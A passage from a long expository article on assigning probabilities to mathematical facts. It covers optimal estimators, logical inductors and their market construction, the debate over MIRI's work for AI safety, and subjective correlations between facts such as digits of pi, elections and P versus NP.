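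The preprint also gives an algorithm that passes the test. For each sentence, the algorithm looks for a reference class, a set of similar sentences that a short program can pick out, and calculates what share of the sentences it has already settled in that class are true. It then checks whether other short programs can find a part of the class where this share is noticeably different, and gives priority to simple classes that survive the check. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its probabilities are not guaranteed to approach the standard axioms as it gets more computing power. The preprint left open whether one program could both pass the test and approach the axioms, which logical inductors later did.

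### Errors that no fast test can predict

Kosoy's own answer to the problem of the number plate is closer to the practice of computer scientists, who often study how an algorithm performs on average over random inputs. For each size *k* there is a probability distribution over questions, such as a random choice among all numbers with *k* digits. Let *f* be 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator *P* is a program that outputs a probability in time polynomial in *k*. Kosoy calls it optimal if, for every rival *Q* that also runs in polynomial time,

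E[(*P* − *f*)²] ≤ E[(*Q* − *f*)²] + ε(*k*),

where E is the average over questions of size *k* and ε(*k*) shrinks towards 0 faster than 1 divided by any power of *k*. Kosoy also allows other choices of how fast ε must shrink. The small allowance is necessary because a rival can always store a finite number of answers.

A nearly equivalent definition requires that no fast program can predict the errors *P* − *f*, even when given *P*'s output. Suppose a fast program *S*, with outputs between −1 and 1, could partly predict them, so that the average of (*P* − *f*)*S* was some positive number *c*. The estimator *P* − *cS* would then have an average squared error at least *c*² lower than that of *P*, so *P* would not be optimal.

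Calibration follows from this. Suppose the test outputs 1 when *P* is between 0.7 and 0.8, and 0 otherwise. If it cannot predict the errors, then about 70 to 80 percent of the statements assigned those probabilities must be true, provided they make up a reasonable share of the questions. Kosoy also proves versions of the addition rule and the rule for conditional probability. The conditional rule eases the earlier difficulty about prices conditional on a false mathematical statement. If a fast program has enough trouble telling that the condition is false, the conditional probabilities are still well defined on average, even in cases where it is false.

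In one example, always answering 50 percent is provably optimal under a standard assumption about one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone picks a random string of bits *x*, applies a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output, and reveals the result but not *x*. They also reveal a second random string, which marks some of the positions in *x*, and ask whether the number of 1s at those positions is odd. The revealed information determines the answer, but no polynomial-time estimator can do noticeably better than always answering 50 percent. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although much of cryptography depends on them.

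Optimal estimators do not always exist. For example, suppose the only question of size *k* is whether the digit of pi at position 10^*k* is even. Kosoy compares methods separately at each size, so at each *k* an optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both "always 0" and "always 1". One of these is exactly right at that *k*, so the estimator would have to be nearly perfect, which rules out always answering 0.5. The problem disappears if the question is about a random position with *k* digits, because each constant answer is then wrong about half the time. The Benford test also avoids the problem, because it measures frequencies across the whole sequence.

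Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator exists for any family in which a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with guesses that are right on average. The one-way function is an example, since whoever picks *x* knows the answer. The estimator tries all short programs on a sample of solved questions and uses the best one. For arbitrary families, the existence proof needs a short hint for each size, which may be slow or even impossible to compute. When optimal estimators exist, any two for the same family differ on average by an amount that shrinks towards 0, so their probabilities are not arbitrary.

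### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Predictions about people raise a similar question, because nobody can repeat one patient's next five years to see how often the patient survives. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose judging a predictor by whether anyone can tell its simulated outcomes from real ones. They assume one fixed but unknown distribution over individuals and outcomes. A test program *A* receives a random individual *i* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The outcome is either the real one or the result of tossing a coin that lands on 1 with the predicted probability for *i*. The predictor passes for a given class of test programs and tolerance ε if, for every *A* in the class,

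|Pr[*A* outputs 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[*A* outputs 1 on simulated outcomes]| ≤ ε.

Real outcomes may be completely deterministic. Suppose that half of all individuals are certain to have outcome 1 and the other half outcome 0, but no efficient program can tell the two groups apart. Predicting ½ for everyone then passes every efficient test, even though it is off by ½ for each individual. Dwork and colleagues call this prediction the best computationally feasible understanding. The same applies to the late digits of pi, with positions in place of individuals, if there is no shortcut for telling the positions apart.

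This definition is also meaningful for a finite set of questions, such as the parities of the nine trillion digits of pi from position 10^12 up to 10^13. A test program with a million of these parities stored in a table would have the right entry for only about one in nine million randomly chosen positions, so it could hardly distinguish the real parities from coin tosses.

Dwork and colleagues vary how much the test program may learn about the predictor. A medical board acting as the tester might see only patients and outcomes, or also the predicted probability for each patient in the sample. It might also query the predictor about other patients, or read its code. If the board sees the predictions for its sample but has no other access to the predictor, the requirement is close to multi-calibration, which means that in every group a simple program can pick out, about 30 percent of the patients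 with a prediction of 30 percent, for example, should have the outcome. Predictors that pass at this level need not be much larger than the test programs, however complicated reality is.

That changes once the tester can ask the predictor questions of its own, because it can then use the answers to easier problems to check the answers to harder ones. Dwork and colleagues show that, if a well-studied counting problem about networks is as hard as researchers believe, a predictor must sometimes do far more computing than any of the programs that test it. A gambler may therefore need more computing than its opponents to set prices that survive their questions.

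### Information for a bounded observer

If the quality of a guess depends on a computing budget, the amount someone can learn from data should too. Traditional measures of information ignore the budget. Claude Shannon's theory measures the uncertainty in a random source, so a fixed sequence such as the digits of pi contains no information. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence, is also tiny for a trillion digits of pi. By either measure, a computation with a known program and input adds essentially no information, even if it takes 12 days and settles a bet.

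Finzi and colleagues replace these with two quantities that depend on the observer. Time-bounded entropy is the part of the data that stays unpredictable to an observer with a given computing budget. Epiplexity is the structure that such an observer can learn, defined as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within the budget. A photograph with its pixels shuffled has high entropy but almost no structure to learn. By contrast, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few simple rules, produces moving shapes that an observer can learn to recognise and predict without simulating every cell.

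Studying examples improves some credences in logical facts much more than others. If late digits of pi are pseudorandom, a bounded observer can hardly improve on a 50 percent credence that a given digit is even, however many examples it studies. Primes have more learnable structure, because they thin out at a known rate and small factors rule out many candidates.

### Choosing the family and the budget

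For the number plate, the way to choose between families is fairly clear. About 6.5 percent of seven-digit numbers are prime, and always answering 0.065 scores about 0.061. A method that first checks for the factors 2, 3 and 5, then answers 0 if it finds one and about 0.24 otherwise, scores 0.049. The narrower family is therefore better for anyone with time for those checks. With more time, they could narrow it further.

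The choice of family could also make any answer look right. Someone might place the trillionth digit of pi in the family of even digits of pi, where the correct credence that a digit is even is always 1. The general Benford test blocks this by requiring that a program can recognise the members of a family within the time limit, and nobody knows how to recognise a late even digit without computing it. Under fairly mild conditions, Kosoy's estimators also stay optimal when a fast program changes how common different questions in the family are, as long as the change does not concentrate on a tiny share of them.

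None of these definitions determines the probability for a single named digit. The Benford test and Kosoy's criterion concern what happens as the questions grow without limit, so a program could answer the first trillion absurdly and still pass. A predictor that gave 0.9 to one digit among nine trillion and 0.5 to the rest would also pass the test of Dwork and colleagues at any realistic tolerance. The case for 0.5 on the trillionth digit is that a method that does well on the whole family gives that answer, and the gambler has no easily computed reason to treat this digit differently.

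That case is much weaker for an isolated conjecture. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and nobody knows whether an odd one exists. Kosoy doubts that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability the way the number plate does. Direct testing settles a bet on the plate, but no finite search could confirm that odd perfect numbers don't exist. A bettor who accepted a proof instead would have to trust its axioms.

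The conjecture also belongs to many families, including claims that no number of a certain kind exists, claims for which a long computer search has found no counterexample, and claims that mathematicians have tried and failed to prove for centuries. The share of true statements may differ between these families, and each has too few settled cases to show whether a fast test could divide it further. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues would still output a number for the conjecture, but their guarantee covers only sentences that belong to an irreducible pattern, and nobody has identified such a pattern that includes this conjecture and has a probability other than 0 or 1.

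## Can a program hold such probabilities?

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, showed that one program can both pass the Benford test and approach the axioms of probability. They found a single condition that implies both properties, and a program that meets it. Anything that meets the condition is called a logical inductor.

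The condition is a weaker form of the ban on Dutch books. As Yuan paraphrases it, a bookmaker with limited computing power must not be able to win arbitrarily large sums from the program without risking arbitrarily large sums.

### A market in sentences

Imagine an exchange that lists every sentence of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the program posts a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence and must buy or sell at that price. The price of a sentence φ on day *n*, written P*ₙ*(φ), is the program's credence in φ on that day.

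A second program, the deductive process, proves sentences and prints them. By day *n* it might have printed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. It makes no mistakes, but it is slow, and good prices should predict what it will print.

The other participants are traders. A trader is a program that writes an order for each day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. The order gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. The function must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly. For example, a trader may shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises from 49 to 51 cents, but it may not buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at 50 cents or above.

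A trader can make money without judging whether a mathematical statement is true. One simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other, so it can profit from a difference between the two prices whatever φ is about.

### What it takes to exploit the market

A trader may hold many shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet, so the definition needs a way to value them. Garrabrant and colleagues use "worlds", which are assignments of true or false to every sentence that follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not". On day *n*, a world is plausible if every sentence printed so far is true in it. Early on, almost any world is plausible, including ones in which simple sums are wrong. As the deductive process prints more theorems, fewer worlds remain plausible.

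Any world W puts a definite value on a trader's cash and shares. Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the trader's daily trades, and consider the set of all values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + T*ₙ*), for every day *n* and every world W that is plausible on day *n*.

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. This means that the trader's losses, valued on any day and in any plausible world, never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible winnings have no limit. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

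Suppose the program prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9, when its nine shares are worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 10 every share it owns is worth $1 in every plausible world. By day 1,010 the trader is $505 ahead, and its gains keep growing, so it exploits the market.

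A trader can also profit from sentences that never get a proof. Say it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the deductive process then prints "φ or ψ", at least ten shares pay in every plausible world, and the trader is at least $5 ahead even if neither sentence can be proved.

The criterion allows any finite loss, but not unlimited losses to the same efficient strategy. The earlier bettor, who sold two bets for 0.75 without noticing that they would certainly pay out 1, could make that mistake a thousand times and still count as a logical inductor.

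### A digit priced at five cents

The digits of pi are an example of how this pressure moves a price. A trader can compute the *n*th digit of pi in time polynomial in *n*, so on day *n* the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" should be close to 0 or 1 once *n* is large. To get digits that traders can't compute in time, Garrabrant and colleagues choose positions with the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number far too long to write out. Sentence *n* says that the digit at the *n*th of these positions is a 7. The example assumes that these digits are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subset in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten.

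Suppose the program prices every such sentence at 5 cents. A trader buys one share at a time, waiting until the deductive process settles it before buying a share in the current day's sentence. About one share in ten pays $1. After 1,000 settled shares, the trader has spent $50 and received about $100.

The trader may lose money at first. Sixty digits in a row without a 7, for example, would cost it $3. But its losses are bounded, because the proportion of 7s approaches one in ten and the trader holds only one unsettled share at a time. If it bought a share every day without waiting for earlier ones to settle, there would always be a plausible world in which all its unsettled shares were worthless, and its possible loss would grow without limit.

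To satisfy the continuity rule, the trader can buy a full share at any price up to 8 cents, half a share at 8.5 cents and nothing from 9 cents upwards. It then earns at least a cent per share on average, so it exploits any market in which the price is below 8 cents on infinitely many days. Another trader can use the limits 9.8 and 9.9 cents, and others can use still smaller margins. If the price is too high, similar traders sell instead. At 15 cents, a seller takes in 15 cents per share and pays out 10 on average. None of these traders can exploit a logical inductor, so its price must approach 10 cents.

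### How to find prices that nobody can beat

It isn't obvious that such a market can exist, because it has to withstand infinitely many traders and set prices that account in advance for orders that depend on those prices. The construction has four steps.

The program first needs a list of all the efficient traders. No general method can tell whether a given program always runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid order within its time limit, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears on this list.

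Next, the program gives each trader a budget. It makes one version of the trader with a $1 budget, another with $2, and so on, and scales down any order that could make a version's total loss exceed its budget in some plausible world. Winnings add to what a trader can risk, so a trader that is $20 ahead on a $1 budget can lose $21 on its next order.

The third step merges all these versions into one trading firm. Trader number *k* joins on day *k*, and the firm copies its version with budget *b* at a scale of 1/2^(*k*+*b*). The firm can lose at most the sum of *b*/2^(*k*+*b*) over all *k* and *b*, which is $2. If any trader can win without limit, the firm's small copy of it also wins without limit, while everything else costs the firm at most $2. The firm therefore exploits every market that any efficient trader exploits. The firm itself is not efficient, but the program only has to be able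 to compute the firm's orders eventually.

The last step sets the prices. Suppose the firm's order for the day involves one sentence. If the firm would buy at a price of $0 and sell at $1, then because its order changes continuously, at some price in between it does neither. If it would buy even at $1, the program sets the price to $1, where a buyer can't make a profit. With many sentences, the prices affect one another's orders, and the argument needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. This theorem states that a continuous rule that moves the points of a solid cube around inside the cube leaves at least one point where it was. Here a point is a complete list of prices, and the rule is

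new price = max(0, min(1, old price + number of shares the firm orders at the old prices)).

If the rule leaves a list unchanged, for each sentence the firm is not trading, buying at $1 or selling at $0, so it cannot make a profit in any world.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the program tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 1/2^*n* dollars on day *n*, whichever world is true. These daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to no more than $1, so the firm's total winnings are limited. It therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

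### What follows from being hard to exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner about mathematics. They designed their program so that a computer can run it and nobody can exploit it in practice. Those are two of the seventeen properties, and ten others follow from them. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked a given property, some efficient trader could make unlimited money from the defect.

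For instance, the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, so they obey the addition rule and give every theorem probability 1. If the price of a theorem stayed at 95 cents after its proof appeared, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 5 cents each time.

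Older methods also became coherent in the limit, but they could assign absurd probabilities to a statement until it was proved. Logical inductors do better because traders can bet on patterns. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. Running the program proves each case, but the *n*th run may take longer than the age of the universe. The price of "the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2" on day *n* still approaches $1, because a trader who bought these shares whenever they were noticeably cheaper would profit every time. The same holds for any list of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

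The prices also come to satisfy logical relations before anyone knows which sentences are true. A digit has exactly one of ten values, so the ten prices for a late digit must add up to nearly $1. If they added up to 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and be sure of a 10-cent profit. This result includes the condition in *Inductive Coherence*. The result about pseudorandom digits adds the frequencies, which that condition could not provide.

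Logical inductors are calibrated in a limited sense. On days when the price of that day's sentence is near 80 cents, the share of true sentences settles near 80 percent if it settles, but it may not. Suppose that sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that one unpredictable digit of pi decides whether the sentences in a block are all true or all false. Then 50 cents is the right price for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true sentences, a reasoner who had always given that price would look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price in this case still approaches 50 cents, as long as the digits are hard to predict.

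Every day, a logical inductor has a price for the last section's conjecture that no odd perfect number exists. If the axioms can prove or refute the conjecture, the price converges to 1 or 0 respectively. If they can do neither, it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. It can't fall to 0 because a trader could then spend 50 cents on a share once the price is below 50 cents, 25 cents on another once it is below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 but would collect an unlimited number of shares, each of which pays $1 in some plausible world.

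If the axioms can't settle whether an odd perfect number exists, then none exists, because a direct check of one would prove that it did. The logical inductor's price for the conjecture that there are none would still settle below $1, however many numbers it had checked. No computable method that becomes coherent in the limit can always become certain of a true generalisation as it sees more examples, which some writers wanted a reasoner to do.

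The consistency of arithmetic is a similar case. On day *n*, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic assigns a probability to "there is no contradiction with a proof shorter than *f*(*n*)". This probability approaches 1 as *n* increases, for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows. But the inductor's probability for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a limit below 1, because the axioms cannot prove that sentence.

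### Prices that refer to themselves

Since the program is computable, sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices. One such sentence is "On day *n*, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents." If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy. If it is 60 cents, the sentence is false and everyone should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the program with no workable price, so orders have to vary continuously with the price.

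With continuous orders, the price of such sentences approaches 50 cents as *n* grows. If the sentence mentions 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents. It gets so close that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on any better than by giving it an 80 percent chance of falling below.

Today's prices also match the program's expectations of its later prices. In the limit, the price of the *n*th sentence in an easily written list equals the program's day-*n* expectation of that sentence's price on any specified later day. If the expected price were higher, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. A logical inductor also trusts its later beliefs. By a related theorem, roughly stated, if it assumes that a sentence's later price will exceed 95 cents, its credence in that sentence today is at least 0.95.

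That trust has to allow for the self-referring sentences. For example, a sentence might state that its own price next year will be below 50 cents. If the price is assumed to be 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so today's credence in it under that assumption should be near 0. The theorem avoids a contradiction by replacing the sharp cut-off with a gradual one, much as the traders do.

### Why nobody runs one

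Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend their program for practical use. To check a single list of candidate prices, it must consider every combination of true and false for the sentences in the firm's order. For 300 sentences, that is about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The program searches for prices by trying one list after another, so it must repeat this check for each list it tries.

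A deeper problem is that nobody can say how long a wrong price will last. In the digit example, a trader that buys a share in the fourth sentence can't buy another until it learns a digit whose position is a number too long to write out. The theorem guarantees that the price will eventually be near 10 cents, but that may be too late to matter. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 for the first trillion days, it would still satisfy the definition.

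No algorithm can calculate, for every theorem and every threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a deadline after which the theorem's price will stay above the threshold. A program that could do this could also decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is ever at or below a threshold after its deadline. That never happens for a theorem, but it eventually happens for any other sentence, because its price has a limit below $1. This is impossible because no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems of arithmetic.

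Logical induction also does not determine one correct price for a bounded gambler, because the prices depend on arbitrary choices. The programmer can list the traders in any order, and the first trader counts for far more than the thousandth. If two logical inductors use different lists, their prices will eventually agree on every sentence that the axioms settle, but may differ on any sentence on a given day, and permanently on sentences that the axioms leave open. The polynomial time limit on traders is also a choice, and a stricter limit makes the program faster but able to detect fewer patterns.

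It is also hard to learn from the program how to weigh a piece of evidence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that how it changes its beliefs is not very transparent. When Zhang proved his theorem about gaps between primes, a logical inductor might have raised its probability for the twin prime conjecture, but the theory does not specify by how much.

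Finally, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to more and more sentences each day, but it has no way to focus its computation on the ones that matter for a decision. It therefore does not provide the theory Savage wanted, which would account for the time and effort that thinking takes.

### Does it capture how mathematicians judge?

David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, raised this last point in the discussion under Yuan's article. He thought the theory promised little on one of the most interesting questions, which is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. In one of his examples, a student has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50 percent sure of it. The student then learns that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring, as a correct formula must. If the student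 had given only a 10 percent chance that the formula was wrong but would still pass this test, the credence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent.

Corfield stressed that mathematicians rely above all on analogies between different areas, often before any theory explains the resemblance. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, replied that the prices do reflect one type of analogy. If an efficient program can list pairs of sentences, one from each area, that are usually both true or both false, the prices in each pair will move close together, except where a difference between the two sentences can be predicted. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this interesting in principle but doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists.

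Benson-Tilsen also argued that if a polynomial-time program could imitate human insight, that program is already on the list of traders, and the prices will be at least as accurate as its predictions. This is correct in the long run, so a good method of judging conjectures will influence the prices if one exists. But the argument does not answer Corfield, because it does not help anyone find or describe that method.

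### The argument over its value for AI safety

MIRI pursued this research because it expected advanced AI systems to reason about computations they could not finish, including their own. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, asked anonymous reviewers, four of its own technical advisers and eight outside experts, to assess three of MIRI's recent papers as part of a funding decision. One of the papers was *Inductive Coherence* and another dealt with learning frequencies; *Logical Induction* was not yet out.

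*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) quotes and answers the doubts, many of which concerned relevance. One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was "not extremely impressed", and another was enthusiastic about the general area but unexcited by the particular problems. Reviewers asked for natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not, and pointed out that a search through all proofs takes exponential time. An internal adviser noted that a system could miss a whole class of patterns and still be perfectly safe, provided it was suitably unsure about what it couldn't prove. An adviser commenting on the third paper, about programs that prove theorems about themselves, expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped.

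Nate Soares, another co-author of *Logical Induction*, agreed that neither of the two papers on probability was compelling alone, but said their value lay in the attempt to combine them, which led to logical induction. He also agreed that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples. He considered the standard example to be the ability to take the axioms of Peano arithmetic as given. Some earlier methods in effect treated these infinitely many axioms as independent guesses, so they gave zero probability to all of them being true and could not assume them. Logical inductors give a positive probability to any consistent set of axioms that a program can list.

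On running time, Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The best existing theory of ideal prediction, Ray Solomonoff's from the 1960s, is uncomputable, so an algorithm that takes doubly exponential time is a step forward. If a rule of thumb approximates a method that would fail even with unlimited resources, it will probably fail too. Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about how far basic research could change which type of AI came first.

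The theorems don't settle either of those questions, but they do show that a reasoner can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox, which answers one of the worries behind MIRI's programme. The adviser's point about safety still stands, because a guarantee that a system will eventually notice every efficient pattern gives no protection during the unknown time before it does. Garrabrant and colleagues also had a more practical aim. Solomonoff's theory combines the advice of many predictors and rewards the accurate ones, and similar methods are now common in machine learning. They hoped that a market of traders would likewise inspire usable algorithms for reasoning about logical facts.

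Ten years later, logical induction still serves mainly as a definition. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, discusses it in connection with programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates with another only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. A version with limited computation either finds a proof in time or does not, and has no intermediate degree of confidence. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence while it searches for a proof, and that a logical inductor's prices make this idea precise. However, the logical induction criterion does not constrain the price on any particular day, so an agent with one afternoon of computing time would still need another method to arrive at a probability.

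## When are a digit of pi and an election correlated?

Prices for single facts leave out how the facts bear on one another. To express that, the gambler has to set one more price, for a bet that pays 1 only if both facts are true. Call the facts A and B, and write P(A), P(B) and P(A and B) for the three prices. The subjective covariance is

cov(A, B) = P(A and B) − P(A)P(B).

This is the amount by which the joint price exceeds the price the gambler would set if A and B had nothing to do with each other. Covariances tend to be small when the gambler is nearly sure of either fact, so statisticians often divide by a measure of the uncertainty. The result is the subjective correlation, which lies between −1 and 1:

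corr(A, B) = cov(A, B) / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))].

The covariance also determines how much learning that B is true should change the price of A. If a bet on A returns everyone's money when B is false, its fair price is P(A and B)/P(B), which equals P(A) + cov(A, B)/P(B). If the covariance is zero, learning that B is true should not change the price of A.

ARC assumes zero correlation between the blues winning the election and the trillionth digit of pi being even. The price of a bet on both is then 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.26. A gambler who learned that the digit was even would still pay 0.26/0.50 = 0.52 for the bet on the blues.

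The prices of the two individual bets do not determine the correlation. If those prices are 0.52 and 0.50, a gambler could price a bet that both are true anywhere from 0.02 to 0.50 without breaking the addition rule, so the correlation could be anywhere from −0.96 to 0.96. The gambler needs a separate reason to choose zero.

### What zero claims

This is because the gambler knows of no connection to bet on, though there may still be one. Suppose the electoral office secretly used the parity of that digit to decide which party comes first on the ballot paper, and first place is worth a few votes. A clerk who knows this, but not the digit, should move away from 0.26, while an outsider has no reason to.

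A gambler can even be certain that the digit and the election are connected and still assign them zero correlation. Suppose the gambler is sure that someone has rigged the election to follow the digit as closely as the two prices allow, but has no idea which parity favours the blues. The joint price should be 0.50 if even digits favour them and 0.02 if odd digits do. Weighting the two possibilities equally gives 0.26 again. Learning the digit would help the gambler predict the election only if the gambler also had some evidence about which parity favours the blues.

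The covariance is also zero for someone who has looked the digit up and found that it is even. For them, the bet on "even" is worth 1 and the joint bet is worth the same as the bet on the blues, so the covariance is 0.52 − 0.52 × 1 = 0. The same holds for any logical fact, so a logically omniscient reasoner would find mathematics uncorrelated with everything, including other mathematics. Correlations that involve a logical fact therefore exist only relative to a computing budget, as does the 50 percent probability for the digit.

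### Displays, announcements and lotteries

Engineers build calculators so that an empirical fact, what the display shows, will match a logical fact. Suppose a machine will print the parity of a distant digit of pi, and the gambler gives it a 99 percent chance of printing the right one. Before it runs, the gambler assigns probability 0.50 to "the digit is even", 0.50 to "the display will read EVEN", and 0.495 to both. The covariance is 0.245 and the correlation is 0.98. If the display then reads EVEN, the gambler's probability for an even digit rises to 0.99. A machine that errs with probability *e* gives a correlation of 1 − 2*e*, so the display of a machine that is wrong half the time is no evidence about the digit.

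Announcements of proofs work in a similar way, though the correlation can be much lower. Suppose the gambler has a credence of 0.80 in a conjecture, and thinks that a trusted group will announce a proof this year with probability 0.10 if the conjecture is true and 0.001 if it is false. An announcement would raise the credence to 0.998, and a year of silence would lower it to 0.78. The correlation between the conjecture and an announcement is only about 0.15, because the gambler thinks silence is likely whether or not the conjecture is true. Evidence can therefore be very strong despite a low correlation if it is unlikely to appear.

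Experts change their minds about mathematics on this kind of evidence. One example involves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. The exponential-time hypothesis is that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above 0. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Another complexity theorist, Aaronson, now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY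 SHIT*, 2026).

A digit of pi can be perfectly correlated with the result of a lottery. Suppose a ticket wins exactly when the digit of pi at a published position is a 7. For someone who knows this rule but not the digit, bets on "the digit is a 7", on "the ticket wins" and on both together each cost 0.10, so the covariance is 0.09 and the correlation is 1. Someone who has not read the rule would put the correlation at 0.

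The same trick could connect ARC's election to a digit of pi if a law awarded a tied election to the blues when some distant digit is even, and to their opponents when it is odd. If the chance of a tie is *t*, the covariance is *t*/4. If *t* is one in a thousand, the covariance is 0.00025 and the correlation is about 0.001.

### P versus NP and its larger cousin

ARC contrasts the election and the digit with two unproved statements from computer science, P ≠ NP and EXP ≠ NEXP, which it thinks might be positively correlated.

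P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Every problem in P is also in NP. P ≠ NP is the claim that some problem in NP is not in P, which would mean that finding an answer to that problem is much harder than checking one.

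EXP and NEXP are defined the same way but allow far more time, 2^(*n*^*k*) steps for an input of length *n* and some fixed *k*. A program can solve any problem in EXP within that time. For a problem in NEXP, it can check a certificate within that time, and the certificate may be exponentially long. EXP ≠ NEXP is the claim that some problems whose certificates can be checked within such a limit cannot be solved within any such limit.

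If EXP ≠ NEXP is true, P ≠ NP must be true too. The proof supposes that P = NP and shows that EXP = NEXP would follow:

1. Take any problem in NEXP, and say that checking a certificate for an input of length *n* takes 2^(*n*^*c*) steps.
2. Add 2^(*n*^*c*) meaningless characters to the end of the input. The check takes as long as before, but the input is now so long that the time is polynomial in its length. The padded problem is therefore in NP.
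3. Since P = NP by assumption, some program solves the padded problem in polynomial time.
4. To solve the original problem, write out the padding and run that program. A fixed power of 2^(*n*^*c*) is still only exponential in *n*, so the original problem is in EXP.

The argument cannot be reversed to show that EXP = NEXP implies P = NP, because an ordinary NP problem has no padding to remove. As far as anyone knows, P ≠ NP and EXP = NEXP could both be true.

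On 3 December 2026, Fortnow described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. So nobody can have proved EXP ≠ NEXP by that date, since it implies P ≠ NP. A proof that EXP = NEXP would have left P versus NP open, but no one appears to have announced one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a gambler gives P ≠ NP a credence of 0.97 and EXP ≠ NEXP a credence of 0.90. EXP ≠ NEXP implies P ≠ NP, so the gambler's credence that both are true is also 0.90.

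| P ≠ NP | EXP ≠ NEXP | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.90 |
| True | False | 0.07 |
| False | False | 0.03 |
| False | True | 0 |

The covariance between P ≠ NP and EXP ≠ NEXP is 0.90 − 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.027, and the correlation is 0.027/√(0.97 × 0.03 × 0.90 × 0.10), or about 0.53. A proof of EXP ≠ NEXP would raise the probability of P ≠ NP to 1. A proof of P ≠ NP would raise the probability of EXP ≠ NEXP from 0.90 to 0.90/0.97, or about 0.93. If someone proved EXP = NEXP, the probability of P ≠ NP would fall to 0.07/0.10 = 0.70.

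When B implies A, their covariance is P(B)(1 − P(A)), which is positive for anyone who knows the implication, gives B some chance and is not yet sure of A. A smart gambler would surely find a four-step proof, so ARC's "might be" is more cautious about the sign than necessary. The size of the correlation depends on the credences, and someone with credences of 0.99 in A and 0.80 in B gets 0.20, while someone with 0.90 and 0.89 gets 0.95. ARC concedes that reasonable people can disagree about the value.

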